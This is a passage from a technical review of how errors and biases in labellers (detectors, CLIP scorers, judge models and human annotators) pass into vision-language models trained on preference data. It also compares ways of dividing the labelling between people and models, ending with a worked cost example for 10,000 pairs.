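With a bonus of 0.02 points per word, the accurate description would still win this comparison, losing only to one that mentioned the dog and was more than 50 words longer. A bias reverses a preference only when it outweighs the real difference in quality, so reversals are most likely when the two responses are similar in quality. Even when it reverses no preferences, the bias makes the trained model's responses longer than correct labels would.

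The derivation assumes that the data cover every response the model might give and that training reaches the minimum of the loss, but real training stops earlier. Detectors also return the same verdict every time for the same input, which makes $q$ either 0 or 1, and the loss then has no finite minimum. The equation therefore predicts the direction of an inherited error better than its size.

Correcting for randomly flipped preference labels doesn't remove a bias. Ouali and colleagues tried one such correction, a DPO variant called cDPO, with an assumed error rate of 10%. At $\beta = 0.3$, the smallest MobileVLM-v2 scored 83.1 on AMBER with cDPO and 83.3 with ordinary DPO. The scores could be this close because CLIP's errors were mostly systematic or because they were rare.

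### Detectors that pass too much or too little

To test directly whether a model inherits an expert's errors, researchers could take a fixed set of preference pairs and reverse every label that depends on, for example, a small animal. They would train one model on those labels and another on labels with the same number of random reversals, then have both describe pictures of small animals. Few published experiments come close to this. The nearest ones replace or weaken the expert and retrain the model, which shows that errors reach the trained model but seldom isolates one kind of error.

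Cao and colleagues used only claims about whether objects exist. They trained two models on labels from DecompGen's standard detector, from a looser one that accepts less certain detections, and from the human list of 80 object categories.

| Labels | LLaVA-1.5: hallucinations, AMBER | LLaVA-1.5: coverage, AMBER | Qwen-VL-Chat: hallucinations, AMBER | Qwen-VL-Chat: coverage, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
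| None | 34.7% | 51.8% | 31.2% | 53.2% |
| Looser detector | 24.0% | 49.2% | 13.6% | 53.1% |
| Standard detector | 8.4% | 43.8% | 9.9% | 53.9% |
| Human list of 80 categories | 12.5% | 39.6% | 13.9% | 46.1% |

A loose detector lets invented objects pass, while a strict detector or a short list penalises real ones. LLaVA-1.5 invented more objects when trained with the loose detector, left more out with the strict one, and left out the most with the short list. Qwen-VL-Chat lost coverage only with the short list. The loose detector reduced LLaVA-1.5's improvement on AMBER by about three-fifths, but Qwen-VL-Chat's by only about one-sixth. The same fault in an expert can evidently harm one model much more than another, and the paper doesn't explain why these two differ so much.

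The experiment also doesn't separate bias from noise. Loosening the detector may have made it consistently accept particular kinds of invented object, or may have made the labels less informative in general. The human list is a clearer case of bias, but Object HalBench couldn't reveal that bias because its scoring uses the same kind of list.

If a detector overlooks small objects, a response can lose points for correctly mentioning a distant bicycle. Cao and colleagues saw little sign of this with their detector. In one photograph of two giraffes, it found a person in the distance who they thought would be hard even for people to notice. But they didn't break down its accuracy by object size, and a few examples can't rule out that it tends to miss small objects.

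Splitting a response into claims helps developers fix these errors, because each judgment comes from a known expert model and they can find and replace a weak one. The team discovered this way that the text-reading model was right only half the time. They also suspect that some of BLIP-2's errors came from awkward questions produced by fixed templates, and suggest having a language model rephrase the questions.

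Averaging over claims can turn a specialist's random errors into a bias against a whole kind of response. Suppose the text reader wrongly rejects half of all correct quotations, and the other checks wrongly reject 13% of correct claims. A fully correct response with seven ordinary claims then has an expected score of −0.13. Adding a correct quotation lowers it to −(7 × 0.13 + 0.5) ÷ 8, or about −0.18. The reader's mistakes are random for any single sign, but over many pairs the labels would teach the trained model not to quote signs. Giving quotations a lower weight, or leaving them unscored when the reader has low confidence, would reduce this effect.

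### CLIP and shared image encoders

CLIP gives its highest scores to images of text. Both captions in a preference pair describe the same image, so any bonus for the image cancels. But when a developer applies one cut-off to all images, as CLIP-DPO does, more captions of text images survive, and these images make up a larger share of the dataset. Ouali and colleagues corrected this by reducing the number of text images, which doesn't correct any tendency to favour captions that quote the text.

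The filters remove long captions because CLIP handles them poorly, so those captions get no labels. If CLIP's choice between captions that differ in a relation, such as "left of" and "right of", is close to random, the resulting labels are mostly noise. If another difference between the captions, such as a brand name, decides the score, the trained model learns a preference based on that difference instead.

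When Ouali and colleagues compared scorers on the smallest MobileVLM-v2, they also tested a second large CLIP model and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP trained with a different loss. The two large CLIP models were trained on different image-text collections, LAION-2B and DFN-5B.

| Scorer | AMBER score | Image recognition, average | Standard vision-language tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 33.9 | 64.2 |
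| Older, smaller CLIP | 79.8 | 42.3 | 63.0 |
| SigLIP | 85.0 | 43.9 | 63.2 |
| Large CLIP, LAION-2B data | 84.3 | 44.2 | 63.7 |
| Large CLIP, DFN-5B data | 85.3 | 43.7 | 63.8 |

Labels from the older CLIP made the model much better at naming the main object in a picture but worse on the hallucination test. The labels were evidently informative about prominent objects but misleading about the rest.

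Ouali and colleagues attribute the problem to a weak scorer, but size can't fully explain it, because the SigLIP model is in the same size class as the older CLIP and did almost as well as the largest scorer. The older CLIP's close resemblance to MobileVLM-v2's own image encoder may also contribute. If that encoder turns a dog and a dark bag into similar lists of numbers, the model will confuse them, and so will a scorer built on the same encoder.

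But SigLIP may be a better scorer than the older CLIP. To decide between the two explanations, a researcher could train a model with a SigLIP encoder on each set of labels separately. If sharing an encoder is the problem, SigLIP's labels should lose their advantage on that model.

### A model that checks its own descriptions

The labeller and the trained model overlap most when they are the same model. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, had LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL describe images and then asked each model separately whether each object it had mentioned was there. The models answered "no" for 44% to 62% of the objects they had invented. They confirmed the other 38% to 56%, with probabilities that overlapped with those for real objects, so no cut-off could separate these invented objects from the real ones.

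If the model labelled its own responses for preference pairs, it would leave around half of the objects it invents unpenalised, and asking it again wouldn't help. A developer could miss this problem by looking only at a common summary measure, which is how often a randomly chosen real object gets a higher probability of "yes" than a randomly chosen invented one. The model scores 90% to 95% on this measure, so the developer might think it was a nearly ideal labeller of its own responses.

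*CLOSE* corrects descriptions as the model writes them and produces no preference pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did train a model on its checks of its own output, in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. In their method, OSCAR, LLaVA-1.5 builds a description sentence by sentence, trying several continuations at each step. It then estimates the probability that each sentence mentions only things in the image. The best and worst paths through this search become preference pairs for DPO.

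Self-checking alone reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object only slightly, from 49.0% to 46.7%, and adding the search brought it to 45.6%. The share fell to 32.0% when the team also added a gate that gives a finished description no credit for quality if it mentions any object missing from the image's annotations. With the gate but no self-check, the share was 44.0%, so the two together did far more than either did alone. The annotations are COCO's human labels, so the most effective version of a method presented as self-supervision depends on human labeling.

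The gate and the test both rely on COCO's categories, which inflates the result. On AMBER, which has its own annotations, the full method lowered the hallucination rate from 31.2% to 22.1% after one round, while coverage fell from 49.6% to 46.0%.

Word lists of this kind have systematic errors too. Wang and Lai checked the 440 objects that the official CHAIR script counted as hallucinations in Qwen3-VL's descriptions of 500 COCO images, and found that 127 were the script's mistakes. It matched the colour orange to the fruit and "seated" to a seat, and it counted the dog in "no dog". A labeller that used this script would penalise a correct description of an orange awning every time, and labelling more images would only repeat the error.

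### Judge models: length, position and style

The evidence that a length bias can pass through training comes from a run in which Li and colleagues always labelled the longest response as the better one, so the labels contained only $b$ in the notation above. Training on these labels lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's perception score but raised its MM-Vet score slightly, from 45.7 to 46.8. Training on GPT-4V's actual ratings gave an MM-Vet score of 49.9. A developer who checked only MM-Vet would have concluded that labelling by length was weak but harmless.

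The experiment shows the effect of labels based only on length, but it doesn't measure how strongly GPT-4V itself favours length. Measuring that would require pairs in which the longer response is known to be worse.

Position bias, a tendency to favour whichever response comes first or last, is easier to deal with because a developer controls the order. Suppose a judge adds 1.5 points to the first response it reads, and the accurate café description is really 1 point better than the other response. The accurate description wins 92% of comparisons when it comes first and 38% when it comes second. In random order it wins 65%, compared with 73% for an unbiased judge. Shuffling turns the systematic error into a random one, which weakens the preference without reversing it. Shuffling can't remove a length bias, because changing a response's position doesn't change its length.

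ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a large vision-language model whose reward model goes further than shuffling. It evaluates each pair in both orders and uses the probabilities from both. *DT2IT-MRM* reports that the developers of R1-Reward, a judge model, tested it with the better response always in first place. A judge that always chose the first response would have scored 100% on that test.

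*DT2IT-MRM* also tests a way to correct judges that score several responses in one request. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labels the data by scoring the responses to a prompt first together and then one at a time. The method keeps a pair only if both rounds score the same response higher. This filtering cut the dataset from 405,000 pairs to 337,000 and raised the trained reward model's accuracy across three benchmarks from 76.9% to 78.7% of pairs. The paper attributes the gain to reduced position bias, but part of it probably comes from the removal of random errors, which asking twice and keeping the consistent answers also achieves.

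GPT-5.2 has a reference answer while it scores, on the reasoning that a judge that can't answer a question can't reliably grade other answers to it. ByteDance Seed also gives its reward model reference answers during reinforcement learning. On the same three benchmarks, GPT-5.2 as a judge without further training was right on 74.1% of pairs, 4.6 points lower than the reward model that learned from its labels. A trained model can therefore outperform its labeller when the labeller has extra information and when many of its errors are random enough to average out.

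*DT2IT-MRM* keeps the reference answers in place throughout its comparison of pipeline steps, so their contribution is unknown. They should help most with questions that have one answer, such as how many people are at a table. No single reference covers every good description of the café, and a judge that follows one too closely may penalise true details that the reference omits.

Style bias can arise even if every label is correct. In MM-RLHF, people ranked responses from a fixed set of models, and the better models usually won. *DT2IT-MRM* argues that a reward model can then learn to recognise the better models' writing style instead of checking the image. To avoid this, its pipeline has one randomly chosen model write all the initial responses to a prompt.

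Its results fit the argument. A reward model trained on 50,000 MM-RLHF pairs scored 94.7% on MM-RLHF's own benchmark but only 51.2% on VL-RewardBench, close to chance. A model trained on the same number of pairs from the new pipeline scored 77.1% and 75.9%. However, the two datasets also differ in their prompts, labeller and mix of tasks, so style is only one possible reason for the gap.

### Traces of editing

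When developers make preference pairs by inserting errors into correct responses, the labels are right, but only the rejected responses have been edited. A reward model can then get every training pair right by detecting signs of editing, without using the image.

One of the altered captions that Ouali and colleagues used to test CLIP shows how easily this could happen. It had an added phrase about a ball, which made it longer than the true caption. If a training set were full of such pairs, a model could do very well by rejecting whichever caption had the extra phrase. The same rule, applied to two ordinary descriptions of the café, would favour the less detailed one.

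ByteDance Seed and *DT2IT-MRM* both warn that reward models trained on inserted errors learn the patterns that distinguish edited from original responses and then generalise poorly. Both base this on earlier studies and don't test it. The probe experiments in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* partly support the warning, because probes trained on altered captions brought no improvement when used to choose among the model's own captions.

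Both teams have alternatives that produce errors without editing. ByteDance Seed generates several responses to questions with known answers, then has vision-language models check each one. It ranks correct answers in the required format highest, then wrong answers in that format, then wrong answers that ignore the format. The useful comparison is between the top two groups, which both follow the format and differ only in correctness. Comparisons with the lowest group could teach a reward model to reward the format itself.

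If all the responses to a prompt are good, the *DT2IT-MRM* pipeline adds noise to the image and has the same model answer again. The new response keeps the model's usual style but contains mistakes caused by the noisy image. If all the responses are poor, a randomly chosen proprietary model writes a better one using the reference answer. Together, the two steps raised the reward model's accuracy from 76.1% to 76.9%, but they also added 50,000 pairs, so the gain may partly reflect the extra data. The proprietary model's responses also bring back some of the style problem, because they come from a different model.

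### Correct details that the trained model can't see

An expert can also pass on errors through the responses it writes. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 10,000 image descriptions written by the stronger Qwen3-VL. The share of LLaVA-1.5's AMBER descriptions that contained a hallucination rose from 31.2% to 62.7%. When they trained it on the same number of its own descriptions instead, the rate was 30.6%. In their explanation, Qwen3-VL mentions details too fine for LLaVA-1.5 to see, so LLaVA-1.5 can't learn to link them to the image and instead learns to add plausible details by guessing.

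LLaVA-1.5 seems mainly to have learned to describe more, as its teacher Qwen3-VL does, and this probably explains much of the increase. The share of mentioned objects that were invented rose only from 7.6% to 9.2%. If each mention has the same independent chance of being wrong, the per-object and per-description rates correspond to about five objects per description before training and about ten after it. At the old error rate, ten objects per description would be enough to put a hallucination in 55% of descriptions. In tests by Wang and Lai, Qwen3-VL hallucinated in 60.1% of its AMBER descriptions, which were about three times as long as LLaVA-1.5's.

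Length doesn't explain everything, though. LLaVA-1.5 also got worse at POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about objects, and it declined further as the number of training descriptions rose from 2,500 to 10,000. This is consistent with the model learning to guess from the data, although training only on long descriptions might also weaken its short answers.

The experiment used imitation, without rejected responses, so it isn't direct evidence about preference pairs. The same risk exists when a stronger model writes the chosen response, because even an accurate label then rewards the trained model for stating details it can only guess. Using pairs of the trained model's own responses avoids this risk.

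### Several experts

Using more than one expert helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three experts are each right on 80% of pairs and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If three expert models are each right 80% of the time and always give the same answer, their majority vote is also right only 80% of the time, even though each pair needs three judgments instead of one. If they always agree on half of the pairs and make errors independently on the rest, the majority is right about 85% of the time.

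Average accuracy can hide kinds of cases where voting makes errors more common. If three independent experts are each right only 40% of the time on some kind of case, their majority is right about 35% of the time, because voting strengthens whichever answer most experts already favour. Three detectors trained on similar photographs may well share such a weakness, such as trouble detecting a black dog in the shade.

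Wang and Lai combined two imperfect signals from the same model: its answer when asked directly about an object, and the output of a small classifier that used the model's internal activity as it wrote the object's name. The classifier placed 68% to 82% of the invented objects that the model had confidently confirmed among the riskiest 35% of mentions, compared with 17% to 29% of the real objects it had confirmed. The two signals therefore made different mistakes, but combining them brought only a modest gain. Across four models, with equal numbers of mentions deleted, the combination let through 22 fewer hallucinations on COCO (95% confidence interval 6 to 39) and 8 fewer on AMBER, a difference that could be due to chance.

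*DT2IT-MRM* uses several models to clean existing preference data. It first uses a vote among reward models to reverse the labels that look most clearly wrong. It then keeps the pairs whose labels match the preferences of the team's own reward model. Several judge models relabel the rest, reading each pair in both orders, and ties are dropped. The starting set of 470,000 pairs gave an overall accuracy of 79.4%. Adding five uncleaned open datasets doubled the data but lowered accuracy to 75.5%, whereas adding the cleaned versions raised it to 80.5%. The two enlarged sets differ by only about 13,000 pairs out of more than 900,000, so most of the benefit of cleaning must have come from changing labels rather than removing pairs.

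This is good evidence that label errors in existing datasets do harm and that other models can repair many of them. But pairs whose labels agree with the team's own reward model skip the last check, so an error that this model shares with the original labeller can stay in the data. The cleaning may also remove real human preferences. On MM-RLHF's benchmark, which reflects its annotators' choices, training on the uncleaned data gave a score of 92.9%, compared with 89.4% for the cleaned data.

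### Leaving uncertain cases unlabelled

An expert can also abstain when it is unsure, as CLIP-DPO does when two captions have similar scores. To measure the drawbacks of such caution, Wang and Lai blocked a growing share of the objects LLaVA-1.5 mentioned in its descriptions of 500 images, starting with the riskiest. Their counts exclude the script's mistakes with words such as "orange".

| Target share of mentions blocked | Invented objects left | Real objects left |
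|---|---|---|
| 0% | 422 | 1,232 |
| 20% | 177 | 1,198 |
| 30% | 86 | 1,103 |
| 40% | 29 | 970 |
| 50% | 13 | 826 |

The first step removed 245 invented objects and 34 real ones, while the last removed 16 invented objects and 144 real ones. These figures describe objects in finished descriptions, but an expert that discards uncertain labels faces the same kind of trade-off. The first pairs it drops contain many errors, while later ones are mostly correct labels on difficult cases, which a model needs to improve on those cases. Discarding uncertain labels also doesn't remove confident mistakes, because a detector that identifies a bag as a dog with high confidence will still label the pair.

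### Human audits and human biases

People can catch errors that all the experts share, but they may need to check more than a random sample. If an expert always fails on a kind of case that makes up 1% of the data, a random audit of 200 pairs will contain two examples on average and none 13% of the time. These failures would barely lower overall accuracy. Cao and colleagues discovered that their text reader was weak by checking each specialist separately. A judge model has no separate specialists to check, but an auditor can group its labels by the kind of claim that decided them, such as counts or quotations, and examine the same number from each group.

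Auditors need to form their own opinion before they see the expert model's. ByteDance Seed has its reward models rank responses first, then shows the ranking to human annotators as initial guidance. Its report describes this as faster and more consistent, and it may well be. But if annotators tend to accept a plausible ranking, the reward model's bias enters the human labels too, and high agreement between the annotators and the model no longer shows that either is right.

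The equation for $\pi_b$ also applies to human annotators. If 50 annotators prefer slightly different answer lengths, their differences average out, but any shared preference for long answers remains. Written guidelines can also create a shared bias. Annotators who take an instruction to penalise every unsupported detail too literally would mark down a response that identifies dark liquid on a garage floor as oil, even if that is the sensible reading. They would all make the same error, just as a detector repeats its error on every run. Unlike a detector, annotators can say that a rule makes no sense, and developers can rewrite it after a pilot round.

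Tiredness is harder to assess, because none of these studies measured how annotators' accuracy changes over a working day. If tired annotators make more random errors, their labels weaken the training signal but don't bias it. If they use a shortcut, such as choosing the response that looks more thorough, they introduce the same length bias that developers worry about with judge models.

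## Dividing the labelling between people and expert models

People and expert models tend to mislabel different pairs, so a developer may get better labels by using both. With substitution, models label everything, as in VLFeedback. Other arrangements keep people involved:

- **Revision:** a model labels or ranks the responses first, and people correct the result.
- **Routing:** a rule sends each pair either to a person or to a model.
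- **Core set:** people label a small part of the data, which then trains or guides the models that label the rest.

Automatically generated preference data can replace many human labels. Li and colleagues used altered web captions in place of human labels, and these improved their reward model by 3 to 5 points more than the same number of RLAIF-V pairs did. But both sources are automatic, so the comparison doesn't show what human labels would have added.

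### Models rank first and people revise

In 2024, Meta used both people and models to build preference data for the image-reading version of Llama 3. Annotators compared two model-written responses on a seven-point scale, and Meta updated the pool of models every week. Annotators could also correct mistakes in the response they chose. The corrected response ranked above the original, which ranked above the rejected one, so one comparison could produce up to three pairs. Meta made corrections optional because they improve quality but reduce the number of comparisons annotators can finish.

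Models supplied further rejected responses. A text-only language model inserted errors into good responses, for example by changing an object or a calculation. Meta also generated several responses with the model in training, kept the best, and used the others as rejected responses. For DPO, Meta dropped older human labels once the model had changed too much, so people had to keep labelling throughout development.

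For Seed1.5-VL in 2025, ByteDance Seed went further towards having people revise a model's work, since its annotators started from a reward model's ranking. They rated several responses on a five-point scale, marked and explained problems such as hallucinations, and corrected the response that needed the least editing.

Annotators who accept a reward model's ranking unchecked can agree with it more often while labelling less accurately. Suppose the model is right on 80% of pairs and annotators working alone are right on 90%, with independent errors. The annotators and the model then agree on 74% of pairs. If the annotators see the ranking and accept it unchecked half the time, agreement rises to 87%, but their accuracy falls to 85%. On a kind of pair that the model always gets wrong, their accuracy falls from 90% to 45%.

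A developer can measure this effect by hiding the ranking on a random share of the pairs. If annotators choose the higher-ranked response much more often when they can see the ranking, it is influencing them. This influence can be helpful, since the ranking may lead them to notice an error they would have missed. The developer can check whether it helps or hurts by comparing annotators' choices with carefully verified labels on a sample of pairs.

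### A human core set

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, built a text-only dataset around a core of human labels. They collected 40 million existing preference pairs and kept 26 million after checking. In each of eight rounds, people labelled a "gold" set and language models labelled a "silver" set. The team trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set. For each gold pair the model got wrong, they looked for up to eight similar pairs in the unverified data. Language models labelled those pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt.

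These rounds produced about a million pairs, and the rest of the process involved no people. A pair could stay without further labelling if its existing label matched the best reward model's prediction. Otherwise, language models chose the label. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check.

In a first-round comparison, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Adding human-labelled examples to the prompt improved on plain language-model labelling by 0.9 points.

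How the annotators worked mattered as much as the fact that they were human. In a separate test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had a language model's notes on the task and what a good response needed. It reached 3.2 points with the full procedure, which also allowed search engines and other language models. The best human labels therefore depended on help from models, although the annotators made the final decisions. A developer who pays for quick, unaided choices may get labels little better than a language model's.

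The core set also determines which weaknesses the process can find. If it contains no questions about signs, the team won't see the reward model fail on them and won't look for more. Errors that the reward model shares with the original labels go uncorrected, as in *DT2IT-MRM*.

Zhang and colleagues hope to split the labelling between annotators and their own reward model in a similar way, but the model's near-chance score on VL-RewardBench suggests that it may be unreliable on pairs unlike those in MM-RLHF.

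### HyPER and the value of a human label

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed HyPER, a method for deciding which pairs people should label. They first built MultiPref, a text-only dataset of about 10,000 pairs, each labelled by both crowdworkers and GPT-4. With both kinds of label available, they could vary which pairs used the human one. They trained reward models on different versions of the dataset and recorded the models' scores on RewardBench, a standard text benchmark.

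HyPER uses these results to fit a regression that predicts the score from the selection. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, an article for the research institute Ai2, explains that the inputs are counts of the human-labelled pairs with certain features, such as a long prompt or two similar responses. The regression is quadratic. With a single feature, and $c$ for the number of human-labelled pairs that have it, the predicted score is

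$$\hat{P}(c) = a_0 + a_1 c + a_2 c^2$$

The predicted gain from one more human label on such a pair is then

$$\hat{P}(c+1) - \hat{P}(c) = a_1 + a_2(2c+1)$$

Suppose $a_1$ is 0.01 and $a_2$ is −0.000005. The first human label adds about 0.01 points to the predicted score, and the 500th adds half as much. The first 1,000 labels together add about 5 points, and further human labels lower the predicted score. The real regression combines several features of each pair, so it can estimate the value of a human label for any pair. HyPER then simulates many selections, predicts the score of each without training a reward model, and chooses the one with the highest predicted score.

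On MultiPref, a selection with about 37% human labels beat a dataset labelled entirely by people. The selected mixes improved RewardBench performance by 7–13% over either source alone, and the method also worked on datasets that weren't used to fit the regression. On other benchmarks, where the reward model picked the best of several responses, the improvement was 2–3%.

The smaller improvement is probably the better guide, because HyPER chooses the selection with the highest predicted RewardBench score, which gives HyPER an advantage on that test. Liu and colleagues also found that as RewardBench scores rise from about 80 to over 90, scores on other benchmarks don't consistently improve.

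Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need human labels, while very complex ones may be as hard for people as for models.

HyPER also takes a lot of work to set up, because someone has to label thousands of pairs twice and train many reward models before the method saves any effort. Reusing the regression on new datasets spreads that work across them. For vision-language models, the regression's features would also have to cover the image, for example by recording whether the answer depends on a small object.

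### Routing compared with plain mixtures

HyPER starts with one set of pairs and chooses who labels each. The fixed-budget experiment by Banerjee and colleagues instead combined human pairs from one source with synthetic pairs from another and varied only the proportions. This difference may explain why HyPER's results seem to conflict with theirs, in which mixtures of human and synthetic data did no better on average than the better single source.

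Suppose a dataset has 8,000 easy pairs and 2,000 hard ones. A model mislabels 5% of the easy pairs and 40% of the hard ones, while people mislabel 10% of each.

| Who labels the pairs | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| The model labels all 10,000 | 1,200 |
| People label all 10,000 | 1,000 |
| People label 2,000 at random, the model the rest | 1,160 |
| People label the 2,000 hard pairs, the model the rest | 600 |

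The random mixture falls between the two single sources, but routing beats both using a fifth of the human labels. A real routing rule can't identify the hard pairs perfectly, so its advantage would be smaller.

The studies also differ in that HyPER compares datasets with the same number of pairs, while Banerjee and colleagues compare datasets with the same price. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, 3,700 human labels cost as much as about 470,000 synthetic pairs, so HyPER's results don't show that human labels were the best use of the money. However, extra synthetic data stopped helping Banerjee and colleagues' models long before that point. HyPER's results are also for reward models, while theirs are for models trained with DPO.

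In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether selecting which comparisons get human labels works better than choosing the same number at random. Their text-only experiment used profiles of simulated people with different preferences. A small language model predicted the preference in each comparison, and the researchers replaced its prediction with the true label in a selected 20% of cases. Models trained on these labels with DPO predicted preferences better than models trained with randomly selected true labels. When the selection favoured a designated group and the people whose preferences the small model predicted worst, it recovered 75–86% of the gap between using only model labels and using only true ones. However, the "human" labels came from a synthetic dataset and counted as correct by definition, which makes them more valuable than labels from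 real annotators.

No published experiment seems to have divided vision-language preference pairs between people and models and then trained on the result. The closest multimodal case is *CropReward* (2026), a dataset about which way of cropping a photograph looks best. Five vision-language judges vote on each of 106,995 pairs, and the votes determine how many people label it. A pair gets two annotators if the vote is unanimous, four if one option has three or four votes and no other has more than one, and six if the vote is closer.

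Depending on how often the judges agree, this system needs between 214,000 and 642,000 human judgements, plus extra reviews when annotators disagree. People provide all the final labels without seeing the judges' votes, so a mistake shared by all five judges can leave a pair with too few annotators but can't determine its label. The task involves taste rather than factual accuracy, so it provides little evidence about how to route factual claims, such as whether there is a dog under the table.

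### Finding pairs for people to review

A routing rule needs some sign that a model's label may be wrong. *RLTHF* (2025), a method for text, gets it from a reward model trained on a language model's labels. The distribution of the reward model's scores on that data reveals groups of pairs that are probably mislabelled, and people correct those. The next reward model is trained on the corrected pairs and the pairs whose labels are probably right. This should work well for occasional mistakes, which don't fit the pattern in the rest of the data. But if the language model always favours longer responses, the reward model may learn that rule too, and its scores will then agree with the wrong labels.

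Another possible sign is the gap between a model's ratings of the two responses. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 people rate pairs of responses to 100 prompts, either as text or as speech. GPT-4o rated the same responses. People agreed more with each other when GPT-4o's ratings of the two responses were far apart, and two other families of models gave the same result. The relationship was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.38 for text and 0.23 for audio.

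For the pairs that the model separated most clearly, one person's rating matched the choice of the full panel of about nine people 76–78% of the time. For the pairs it separated least, one person's rating matched 49–52% of the time, no better than chance. Broukhim and colleagues suggest using two raters when the gap exceeds 23 points out of 100 for text, or 9 for audio, and three raters otherwise. Using two raters instead of three cuts the cost of labelling those pairs by about a third.

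The same rule could help choose image pairs for human review, but nobody in this study judged images. The rule predicts agreement between people, who can largely agree on a wrong label.

Ding and colleagues compare a labeller with other models instead of relying on its own certainty. Let $p$ be the probability the labeller gives to the first response being preferred, and $\mu$ the average probability from several reference models. The expected squared error of the labeller's prediction, treating $\mu$ as the true probability, is

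$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

If the labeller is undecided, with $p = 0.5$, then $s$ is 0.25 whatever the other models predict. If $p$ is 0.9, then $s$ is 0.09 when the others agree, with $\mu = 0.9$, but 0.57 when $\mu$ is 0.3. A confident label that other models dispute therefore takes priority over an uncertain one. The full method multiplies this score by weights that favour particular people, so that the human labels don't all go to improving the average. A mistake that all the models share still gets a low score.

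Uncertain pairs may also be poor training material even with correct labels. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected text responses from 30 models and tested different ways of choosing two for each prompt. A language model provided the labels. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome raised the DPO-trained model's average score by 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. Choosing pairs that could plausibly differ greatly in quality raised it by 0.120. With that approach, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs did better than 60,000 random ones. For training reward models, uncertain pairs did about as well as random ones.

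A developer who sends every uncertain pair to people may therefore be paying for labels that barely help. If two descriptions of the café are equally good, dropping the pair is cheaper. If the model is uncertain whether a dark shape is a dog, one response may be much better than the other, and a human label is worth having. The rating gap is small in both cases, so the rule also needs to account for what the responses disagree about.

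Uncertainty thresholds can determine how many items go to people. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two such thresholds in general data annotation to divide items between a fast language model, a slower reasoning model and human experts. It sets them so that the labelling error stays below a chosen limit with high probability. In experiments, it cut annotation costs by 78.51%. Mistakes can still concentrate in one kind of item when the limit covers only the overall error, so a preference dataset with very different kinds of claim may need separate thresholds for each.

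### An allocation for 10,000 pairs

Suppose a developer has 10,000 response pairs and wants to divide them by the kind of claim on which the two responses differ. The error rates and mix of claims below are assumed, and the prices are based on those in LLaVA-RLHF and Multimodal RewardBench.

- **Checkable object claims (7,000 pairs).** Specialist models are confident about 6,300 pairs and mislabel 5% of them. They mislabel 40% of the other 700. Crowdworkers mislabel 10% of both groups and cost $0.30 per judgement.
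- **Specialist knowledge (2,000 pairs),** such as questions about medical scans. Two judge models agree on 1,500 pairs, but 20% of those labels are wrong. On the other 500 they disagree, so picking one judge's answer is right half the time. Experts mislabel 5% and cost $250 an hour, or $20.83 for a five-minute judgement.
- **Contested safety judgements (1,000 pairs).** These have no single correct label. Each needs ratings from five people with different backgrounds, at $0.30 per rating.

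The developer sends people all the safety pairs, along with any other pairs for which the models' labels conflict or have low confidence. People also check a sample of the models' high-confidence labels.

| Type of claim | Labelled by models | Labelled by people | Model labels checked | Human judgements | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 6,300 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | $300 |
| Specialist knowledge | 1,500 | 500 | 100 | 600 | $12,500 |
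| Contested safety | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 | $1,500 |
| **Total** | **7,800** | **2,200** | **400** | **6,600** | **$14,300** |

At a cent per judgement, the models would add about $110. Having people label everything would cost about $45,300. Before any corrections from the checks, the expected numbers of wrong labels for the two kinds of claim with correct answers are as follows.

| Type of claim | Models only | Divided | People only |
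|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 595 | 385 | 700 |
| Specialist knowledge | 550 | 325 | 100 |
| **Total** | **1,145** | **710** | **800** |

Dividing the labelling between people and specialist models produces fewer errors than human labelling for less than a third of the price, but only because the models are better than crowdworkers on the object claims where the models are confident. On claims that require specialist knowledge, dividing the work leaves more than three times as many errors as using experts throughout.

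Human labels on uncertain object claims cost $1 per error removed, while expert labels on disputed specialist questions cost about $46. A developer with less money could drop the 500 disputed specialist pairs and save about $10,400. The model would then get no feedback on what may be the hardest specialist questions, so dropping them is reasonable only if users rarely ask such questions.

The 300 checks on confident object labels test the most important assumption, that the models get only 5% of these labels wrong. If that is right, crowdworkers should disagree with the models on about 42 of the 300, mostly because of the crowdworkers' own mistakes. If the models' error rate is actually 15%, they should disagree on about 66. The 6,300 labels would then contain 945 errors, compared with 630 if crowdworkers did the labelling. Dividing the checks evenly among six kinds of claim, such as counts,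 positions and small animals, gives 50 for each. If the models always mislabel one kind, crowdworkers should disagree with them on about 45 of its 50 pairs.

The developer should keep all five ratings for each safety pair instead of reducing them to a majority vote. Five may still be too few. In the text condition of the study by Broukhim and colleagues, a single rating had a reliability of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard formula gives a reliability of 0.61 for the average of five such ratings and 0.76 for the average of ten. The responses rated in that study were deliberately innocuous, so contested ones may need more raters. Going from five to ten ratings per pair would cost another $1,500, the price of 72 expert judgements.
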